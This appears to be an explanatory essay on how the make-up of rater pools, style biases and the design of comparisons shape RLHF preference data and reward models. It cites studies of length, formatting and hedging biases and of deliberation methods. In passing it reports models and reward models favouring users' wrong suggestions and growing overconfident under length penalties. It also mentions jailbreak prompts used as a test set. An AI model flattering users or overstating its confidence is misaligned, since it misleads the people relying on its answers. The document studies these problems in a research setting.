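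The make-up of the pool still matters. If 75% of the public held A's position but only 60% of a company's contractors did, the contractors would pick B and a representative sample would pick A.

If raters cared more about polish than about the position, B could win even if every rater agreed with A. But if half the raters on each side were indifferent to polish, A would narrowly win the 60% case, with 50.6%. A would also win, with an average of 54.5%, if each side had the more polished answer equally often over many comparisons. Shared taste distorts the record of values most when the more polished answers tend to take one side, for instance because the model that writes the most polished answers has a political slant.

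### Who likes long, formatted answers?

Scale AI's SEAL Showdown leaderboard has an unusually wide range of voters. *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025) calls its rankings representative and says the users come from more than 100 countries. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that they are contributors to the company's Outlier platform who vote without pay and get free use of expensive models.

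About 32% of the users live in Asia, 25% in North America and 20% in Europe. But their median age is 31, and only 7.4% are 55 or older. Scale AI reports that 88.6% have a college degree, although it counts people who are still studying. The group is broad, but it is too young and educated to represent any public. These users still favoured longer and more heavily formatted answers when Scale AI adjusted for the strength of the models, so a university education evidently doesn't remove that taste.

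French-speaking voters respond to presentation too. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzes about 137,000 decisive votes on compar:IA, the French site that replayed stored answers. Bold type and a varied vocabulary were the features most consistently associated with winning. In the Arena's original style control, bold type had the smallest weight of the four features. French voters may care more about bold type, or the difference may come from the analyses, which used different models and adjustments.

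Community Alignment's annotators are more demographically balanced than Anthropic's or PRISM's, yet Movva and colleagues found that layout had a larger effect in Community Alignment than in the Arena. This is evidence against the hope that a balanced pool would care much less about layout, though it doesn't prove that Community Alignment's annotators cared more, because the features measured in the two datasets aren't identical.

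*HumT DumT* (2025) directly tests whether a preference about manner differs between groups. It measures how human-like a text's tone is and finds that people slightly prefer less human-like answers across several large preference datasets. In PRISM, this preference did not differ significantly by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models. The test could have missed a small difference, and preferences about length may still vary between groups even if preferences about tone do not.

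A minority of PRISM's participants seem to prefer shorter answers. A company could hire more people like them, but its pool of raters would then be less representative.

### Do different groups prefer different models?

Group differences are easier to find in rankings of models. Gu reports that ChatGPT tied with Claude for first on SEAL Showdown among users aged 18 to 30, led among those aged 30 to 50, and tied with Claude and Gemini among those over 50. Gemini also tied for first in Africa and Oceania, while ChatGPT led alone in Europe.

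Gemini's models write the longest answers on the site, so older users may like length more than younger ones do. But models tie when there are too few votes to tell them apart, which happens more often in small groups. About 8.6% of users are from Africa and 2.1% from Oceania, and few are over 50, so Gemini could have tied for the top in these groups without being any more popular there.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* also reports that age divided people more than any other demographic trait, and that a model's rank could shift substantially between age groups. Differences this large are a good reason to include older people, whatever the cause. The age groups could differ in their taste in presentation, the questions they ask or the standards they hold an assistant to.

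In the same study, participants called a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, but on the overall winner only 10% of the time. If they answered both questions about the same comparisons, then in at least 55% of cases they picked a winner without seeing any difference in trust, ethics or safety. They may have used another standard, such as accuracy. But most of these choices can't have been based on ethical differences, and a different sample of people would probably not have found many more in the same conversations.

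Experts might care less about presentation because they can judge the substance. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared professions using job titles from Showdown users' résumés. Adding profession to a formula that already contained the style controls improved its predictions of the winner, even when they also adjusted for the prompt's topic.

The statistical test behind this result compares how well the formula fits the votes with and without information about profession. If profession made no difference, the test statistic would average 209, the number of quantities added to the formula. It was 393, or 305 after adjusting for topic. This is strong evidence that profession makes some difference, but the improvement in fit is spread over about 108,000 votes, so knowing profession helps very little in predicting each one.

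Gu and colleagues seem to have tested whether the models' strengths differ by profession, since 209 is 11 times 19, the number of extra scores needed to let 20 models have different strengths in each of 12 professions. If so, their formula gave every profession the same weights for length and formatting. The result would then show that lawyers and engineers prefer different models, but not whether either group is less swayed by a long answer.

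Software engineers judging coding answers gave higher scores to all four versions of Claude 4.5 than other users did. They may have noticed that the code was better. They also ask different questions, such as how to manage large clusters of servers, and Claude may be better at those. To separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the task, experts and lay people would have to judge the same answers.

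There is less evidence on how groups respond to confidence. Rathi and colleagues found that the same bilingual people tolerated hedges more in Japanese than in English, so hiring Japanese speakers to rate English answers might not reduce the penalty for hedging.

### Different people and different answers

With Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025) tried to improve both the raters and the choices they were shown. They hired 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling platform. Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. The annotators went through training and attention checks, and two-thirds of the comparisons were in languages other than English.

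For each country, Zhang and colleagues also built a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, with 2,215 people in all. They avoid calling these subsets representative because they didn't balance them by education or region. They use that word only for a separate survey of 15,000 people, whom the polling company YouGov recruited in the same five countries.

The survey was meant to measure how much people's values differ when the answers let them show it. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice. For most prompts, the answers varied along one of two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression.

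Participants could choose an answer from either end, a balanced one, or the ordinary answer of a Llama model. Their choices varied widely within every country. Zhang and colleagues then scored 21 models' answers to the same prompts. In English, almost all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side, and their range covered only 41% of the participants' preferences.

Even a representative pool of raters can't reveal much about its values by choosing among answers like these. When a model wrote four answers in the usual way, at least one leaned traditional only 15% of the time on average. A religious rater would usually have to choose among secular answers, and might well pick the one with the best layout.

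To get more varied answers, Zhang and colleagues used a short prompt instructing one model to write four responses that "represent diverse values". The model wrote the four together, so it could make each one different from the others. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. In Community Alignment's opening turns, annotators chose among three answers written this way and one ordinary Llama answer.

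To test how much the choice of answers matters, Zhang and colleagues replaced the raters with an AI judge that always favoured a given value, such as traditionalism. They then trained models on the judge's choices among answers to PRISM's prompts. When the answers came from PRISM's 21 models, the trained models beat their original versions on that value only about half the time, no better than chance. When a single model had written contrasting answers, the trained models won roughly 70–90% of the time. The judge made mistakes, but it was the same judge in both cases, so the difference came from the answers.

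### Why the contrast with the Arena is hard to read

Community Alignment's annotators leaned towards agreeable answers much less than the Arena's visitors did, but the two projects differed in more than their pools of raters. Unlike Arena visitors, Community Alignment's annotators were trained and paid by the hour, judged some prompts that other people had written, and mostly saw contrasting answers from a single model.

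Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena visitors may pick the answer they personally like, while Community Alignment annotators may judge with values in mind. If so, the same person could vote differently in the two projects.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) shows a similar problem in other datasets. PRISM participants tended to favour the more polite answer, but Arena voters did not. Arena voters may care less about politeness, or politeness may matter less when people want help with code than when they are discussing religion. The two groups also compared different kinds of answers, which gave them different chances to show their tastes. On a 0-to-1 measure of how relevant a trait was to the comparisons, structured formatting scored 0.71 on the Arena and 0.20 in PRISM, which had asked models for very short answers.

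An experimenter could separate the effects of the pool and the task by having Arena visitors judge Community Alignment's answers and Community Alignment's annotators judge the Arena's. The pool would be responsible for the difference in agreeableness if it depended on who was judging, and the task would be responsible if it depended on which answers they judged. The published Community Alignment data already allow part of this test. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten annotators judged the same set of answers, so a researcher could check whether older or better-educated annotators give less weight to layout when judging the same answers.

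### Raters who judge by different criteria

A wider pool also brings in people who want different things from an assistant. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read the instructions that PRISM's 1,500 participants had written for an ideal model. Truthfulness came up most often, in 49% of them, while most other values appeared in fewer than a quarter. People who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views.

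These percentages show what came to mind when people wrote a few sentences, and the two human coders agreed only moderately on how to classify the responses. Participants rated factuality as very important when the survey asked about it directly, so many of those who didn't mention truth presumably still wanted it. The different meanings are a more serious problem for RLHF, because two raters can choose opposite answers while both trying to pick the more truthful one, and the data will show only that they disagreed.

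Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this kind of missing information hidden context. It includes anything that affects a vote but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater was or which instructions she had. They prove that standard training combines such votes by a rule equivalent to the Borda count, a voting method that political theorists have studied for a long time. If people compare every pair equally often, an answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the others:

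$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers. With enough votes, the reward model ranks the answers in the order of their Borda counts.

This rule can let a shared taste override a majority's values. Suppose 60% of raters hold one moral position and 40% hold the opposite one. Answer A states the majority's position plainly. Answers B and C state the minority's position, but B is well written and C is clumsy. This time everyone votes by position first and uses style only to break ties. A therefore gets 60% of the vote against either B or C, while B gets 100% against C.

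A's average win rate is 60%, and B's is 70%, the average of 40% against A and 100% against C, so B gets the highest score. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes puts B about 0.3 above A and predicts that B would beat A 58% of the time, but B actually wins only 40% of the time. B ranks first because everyone agrees about its style, and A would have won if C had not been in the set.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, point out that developers usually pay only one person to judge each pair. They prove that in this case, if one answer beats all the others in the recorded votes, the reward model gives it the top score. But the recorded "majority" for each pair is then one person's vote. If a different randomly chosen rater judged each of the three pairs, A would beat both rivals only 36% of the time, and B 40%. In the remaining cases, the votes would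 form a circle. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts at once, so it may still average over raters who never judged the same pair.

When several people judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues suggest recording only the majority's choice before training. That would put A first, since it wins both its comparisons. But it would treat a 51% majority the same as a unanimous vote.

Neither rule accounts for how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would rather read about something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less.

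Say the information is worth 10 points to a low-income student and annoys any other student, a loss of 1 point. If 20% of the customers have low incomes, mentioning the grant gives an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2 points, but gets only 20% of the votes. If the company then recruited a more representative group, in which 40% have low incomes, the average benefit would rise to 3.4 points, but mentioning the grant would still lose by 60% to 40%. A representative group gives the minority its proper share of the votes, but the minority can still be outvoted when it would gain far more than the majority would lose.

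Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the votes lead to the ranking with the highest average benefit if the differences between raters behave like random noise that is much the same for every answer. But they prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

Hidden context can come from the task even when the raters are the same. Anthropic asked for the more helpful reply in one part of its dataset and used a separate harmlessness task in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to give a harmful reply. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful reply higher 52.4% of the time, and the one trained on harmlessness did so 3.7% of the time. The model trained on both, without information about which instruction lay behind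 each vote, did so 25.1% of the time.

Their alternative method predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. The range is wider where votes conflict. In one version, the model scored the harmful reply higher 32.1% of the time when it used the average score, but 13.4% when it used a score near the bottom of the range. Using the lower score did not make it less accurate at judging helpfulness.

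A wide range can show a developer that raters disagree, but a dispute about bullet points would widen it just as a dispute about religion would. If all raters like polish equally, their votes on it won't conflict, so the method will treat that taste as shared.

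## Can comparisons be designed to capture considered values?

Recruiting a wider range of raters can't remove a taste that nearly everyone shares, but changing what raters are asked to do might. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to accept a promotion that would move her 300 miles away from her elderly mother. Answer A tells her to take the job and fills a page with bold headings and a list of benefits. Answer B tells her to stay, in four plain sentences. A rater picks A, and the dataset records that A beat B.

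The layout may have impressed Ruth, or she may have skimmed B and missed its best argument. She may also believe that adult children shouldn't give up their careers for their parents. A developer who wanted to learn about that belief could make the answers look alike, get Ruth to think for longer, or ask her what matters in such a decision before showing her any answers.

### Matching the answers

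In a style-matched comparison, both answers have the same length and layout. For the promotion question, a developer could ask one model to argue for each choice in 120 words of plain prose, then check the word counts. If Ruth now picks the advice to stay, layout or skimming probably decided her first vote. The new vote is better evidence of what she would advise, but it doesn't show why. She may think children owe their parents care, or she may expect the woman to be lonely in a new city.

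Matching can change which position wins. In the invented example about work and family, the answer that 60% of raters agreed with lost only because the other answer was more polished.

The developer has to use the same layout for both answers, not just the same model, because layout still had large effects in Community Alignment.

Other kinds of manner are harder to match. If only one answer needs a warning about the mother's health, cutting the warning to equalise the lengths removes content. Adding or removing a hedge changes what an answer claims. If the woman has already said she wants the job, two answers that give opposite advice can't agree with her equally.

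Matched pairs also limit what the reward model can learn, because if both answers always have the same length, the votes contain no information about whether length is good or bad. The reward model may already favor longer or shorter answers because of its earlier training, and the matched votes would not correct this if the chat model later began to write longer answers.

### Correcting the reward model

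A developer can instead keep the ordinary votes and adjust the reward model, much as style control adjusts a ranking. *One Bias After Another* tested how well such efforts had worked in five public reward models, using school maths problems. For each problem, a small Llama model wrote a wrong answer (184 words on average) and a correct one (171 words), then rewrote the correct one at greater length (477 words). A reward model without a length bias would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was short or long.

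| Reward model | Picks correct answer, concise | Picks correct answer, verbose | Verbose, after a further correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, an older model, could not tell right answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it did well when the right answer was much longer. The other four models' developers had curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the models ended up penalizing length instead. AllenAI's model picked the correct answer 25 points less often when that answer was verbose. A reader might reasonably dislike the padding, but hardly enough to prefer a wrong answer.

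The last column shows the result of a correction inside the reward model. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers before giving it a score. The researchers averaged these lists for verbose answers and for concise ones, and treated the difference between the averages as the direction that represents length. They then removed the component along that direction from every answer's list before scoring it. Accuracy on concise answers barely changed for the four newer models. DeBERTa's accuracy fell back to chance, because its scores had depended mostly on length.

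The same method cut the average penalty for hedging a correct answer to about zero, but it didn't work for sycophancy. When the researchers added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that a reward model could judge correctly, the five models favoured the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement also made the models less likely to side with users who were right.

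Correcting one bias can also make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a Llama chat model with 3 billion parameters on the scores of a public reward model, minus a penalty for length:

$$\text{reward} = r - \lambda \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

The model was trained four times each with λ set to 0, 4 and 8. With λ at 8, a 25-token caveat lowers the model's reward by 2 points.

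The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, the right answer had the higher confidence 65% of the time, down from 72%. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady throughout, so a developer who tested only that would have missed these problems.

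Lamparth and colleagues explain that hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already favour confident answers. This is plausible, though accuracy may have dropped for a separate reason, such as the model having less room to work out an answer. The experiment also used only one small chat model and one reward model. Sycophancy didn't clearly change, but a length penalty could still favour siding with the user. The researchers examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, and found that answers siding with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

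Developers usually check a correction by scoring a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can distinguish a removed bias from one that has moved elsewhere, even if the tester knows how good every answer is. Training shifts the chat model towards answers that may not resemble the test set, and those answers depend partly on the model it started from. The researchers recommend training at least two different chat models on the corrected reward, or using that reward to pick the best of many answers, and then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the results. None of the 30 published methods they surveyed came with all the evidence needed. The 30 included the correction from *One Bias After Another*, which Lamparth and Fein had also worked on.

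### Slowing raters down

Ruth may have picked answer A because she was in a hurry, so a developer could show her the same pair again a week later with the positions swapped. In the kidney study, people made their usual choice on some hard pairs 86% of the time. If a person's choices are independent each time, the majority of three votes would match the usual choice about 95% of the time. Collecting three votes is a good way to reduce noise, though it triples the cost, but it also strengthens any consistent bias. A rater who picks the longer of two equally good answers 56% of the time would pick it 59% of the time by majority of three.

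An option to abstain would let Ruth say that she has no view, or that she would need to know more about the mother's health. The Arena's buttons for a tie and for two bad answers don't let voters say either. Abstentions would keep some non-attitudes out of the data, but if conscientious raters abstained more than careless ones, the remaining votes could be worse on average.

Extra time is most useful when the rater has something to check. Ruth has little to look up for the promotion question, and she might spend the time on the headings. Requiring a written reason might make her notice that the two answers give opposite advice. But having to give reasons could also make her choice worse, as in the jam and poster experiments.

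### Deliberating in groups

Other people can raise considerations that a rater wouldn't have thought of. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, measured people's positions on British political questions before and after a structured exchange of views. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

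Participants worked in groups of about five. Each spent five minutes privately writing an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many statements meant to express the group's common ground, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. The system treated the predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the statements that did best. Participants ranked these, wrote criticisms of the winner, and ranked a revised set. Each question took about 15 minutes.

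The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group split four to one scores 80 − 20, or 60 points. Across three sets of groups, agreement rose by an average of about 8 points. If one person in a group of five changes sides, the score moves by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person joining the majority in every five discussions. In 60% of rounds, participants said their own view hadn't changed.

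In a separate experiment, 372 people rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and agreement didn't change. So exposure to other views wasn't enough to bring people together. People converged similarly in rounds where a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the process mattered more than the AI.

Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit didn't change. A single vote therefore doesn't show whether an opinion would shift after an hour's discussion.

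But convergence doesn't prove that people's judgment improved. The assembly had no expert testimony, and the system didn't check facts, so a group could agree on a mistake. The researchers measured positions right after the discussions and didn't report whether the changes lasted. The wording of the statements may also account for some of the change, since the system selected statements it predicted participants would approve.

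The manner of a statement affected participants' judgments here too, even though they had just written out their own opinions and read a summary of everyone else's. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, but the AI's statements averaged 126 words and the humans' 105, and longer statements tended to be ranked and rated higher. After an adjustment for length, participants still agreed more strongly with the AI's statements.

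Discussion doesn't always change positions. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in which one person in each political conversation could use an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. Their partners reported better conversations, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views, but policy positions didn't detectably change. The assistant was meant to help people talk to each other rather than find common ground. People who keep their position after a good conversation may have already considered it carefully, or they may just be stubborn.

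Neither study asked people to judge AI answers. A developer could have Ruth and four other raters discuss the promotion before they vote, but unlike a law, advice about a mother and a job doesn't have to be the same for everyone. If the discussion led the group to agree on staying, the developer would know less about the range of reasonable answers than if the raters had voted separately and explained why they disagreed.

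### Asking about values first

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, collected people's reasons without showing them two answers to compare. They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three messages to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked what to do. In another, a parent wanted a ten-year-old to do his homework instead of sitting at his computer. In the third, someone asked what weapons the January 6 rioters had used.

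A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked participants what an AI system should consider in replying. If a participant gave a slogan, such as "abortion is murder", the chatbot asked what good the slogan was meant to protect, or what the participant had paid attention to in a similar decision. It could also ask about someone the participant admired. The aim was to list the things the participant pays attention to because they matter in themselves. For example, when you choose a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, you may look for a place where the two of you can talk intimately. That concern would count as a value, while checking that the restaurant is open would not.

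GPT-4 turned the list into a "values card" with a title and a short summary, and the participant could edit the card until satisfied. 97% of participants produced a card. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 85 values.

Each participant then read three stories, also written by GPT-4, about a person who moves from one value to another, and judged whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count a value as wiser if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with other concerns. If most participants agreed that a move made the person wiser, it became an arrow between two cards, labelled with the context where it applies. The 85 cards and 100 arrows make up the researchers' "moral graph".

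To find the leading values for a context, the researchers used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. If people judge value B wiser than A, and others judge C wiser than B, both judgments raise C's score, whereas a simple count of votes for C would include only the second. The most common card among participants who had had or considered an abortion was "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers added more participants' judgments, the card rose towards the top of the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes. They take this as a sign that the method can bring out expertise without anyone choosing the experts in advance. This is only one example, though, and the card came from about 13 of 60 conversations with these participants.

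Ruth might begin the interview by saying "family comes first". When asked about a similar decision of her own, she might remember turning down a job to stay near her father and later learning that he had hated being the reason. Her card could then list signs that the parent wants the child close, and ways to stay involved from a distance. Ruth might now find both answers inadequate, because neither told the woman to ask her mother what she wanted. Ruth's choice between the answers could not have revealed that, however well matched they were.

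However, a different question might have produced a different card. If the chatbot had asked about someone Ruth admires, she might have thought of an aunt who left home and built a career. This is the problem of constructed preference again, and the interviewer's questions influence the result more than the layout of a ballot would. The stories are even more leading, because Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write them so that each change would look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A participant who reads one and clicks "yes" is making a quick judgment of a model's prose, much like any other rater.

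### How far to trust the endorsements

Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt the process had represented them well. Participants also saw their own value in the finished graph, between one that others considered wiser and one that others considered less wise, and 89% agreed that its position was fair. That is more impressive than approving your own card, because it includes accepting that other people found something wiser. But participants answered straight after talking to an attentive chatbot that had put their thoughts into tidy words, and people tend to rate agreeable chatbots highly.

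Participants also chose which cards were wise to apply to their message. They picked cards written for that message 38.2% of the time they saw them, and cards written for the other two messages 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values carry over to new situations, but the figures would look the same if participants had clicked without much thought, or if the cards were so general that they fitted almost anything.

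Klingefjord and colleagues criticize a rival approach, Collective Constitutional AI, as vague. In this approach, which Anthropic described in 2023, members of the public propose written principles and vote on one another's proposals, in a process designed to find principles with broad support across groups that otherwise disagree. A language model then uses the principles to choose between answers, and developers train on its choices. The proposals included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice". Unlike a click, such a principle can at least be debated in public. But in the case of the promotion, a principle about respecting personal freedom could support either answer, and the model would have to work out how to apply it.

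The researchers ran the public-principles process with comparable samples, and participants rated it lower than the moral graph on every question about legitimacy, such as whether they trusted the process. However, the moral graph was the researchers' own method, and its personal interview may explain some of the difference.

In both approaches, someone else also decides what the public gets to discuss. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviews ten public participation projects that OpenAI funded in 2023 through its Democratic Inputs programme, which also supported the moral graph. It finds that the projects shared mostly unspoken assumptions, and it encourages other forms of participation that might come from outside the technology industry.

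### Cost, fluency and training

If a group of five spends 15 minutes on each question, covering the 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's last training stage would take nearly 39,000 person-hours. Limiting discussions to the 1% or so of prompts that openly ask for a moral judgment would reduce this to about 390, which a large company could easily manage. But most of the values in preference data enter through ordinary requests, which this selection would miss. The moral graph covered three messages and took participants a median of 15 minutes each, or roughly 125 person-hours in total.

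These methods also favour people who express themselves well. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later paper about the Habermas Machine, warns that if the system misinterprets people who struggle to explain their views, its statements will reflect the more articulate members of a group. Language models may also predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. A participant in the moral graph could edit her card, but she would need some confidence to correct the chatbot's polished summary. Ordinary comparisons have an advantage here, because each person's click counts equally, however well they write.

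A developer would still need a judge to turn a moral graph into training data. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest finding the leading card for each context and having annotators, or a language model, rate how well each answer follows it. With the card, the judge would have more guidance on what to look for than most raters get. But a hurried annotator might still rate a longer answer as more faithful to Ruth's card because it mentions more of the items on her list.

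Klingefjord and colleagues had not finished training a model on a moral graph when they published their paper. They said they didn't know whether users would prefer talking to such a model, but hoped to find out soon. If users decide after a single conversation, the length, confidence and flattery of its answers could sway them, as happens with other raters.
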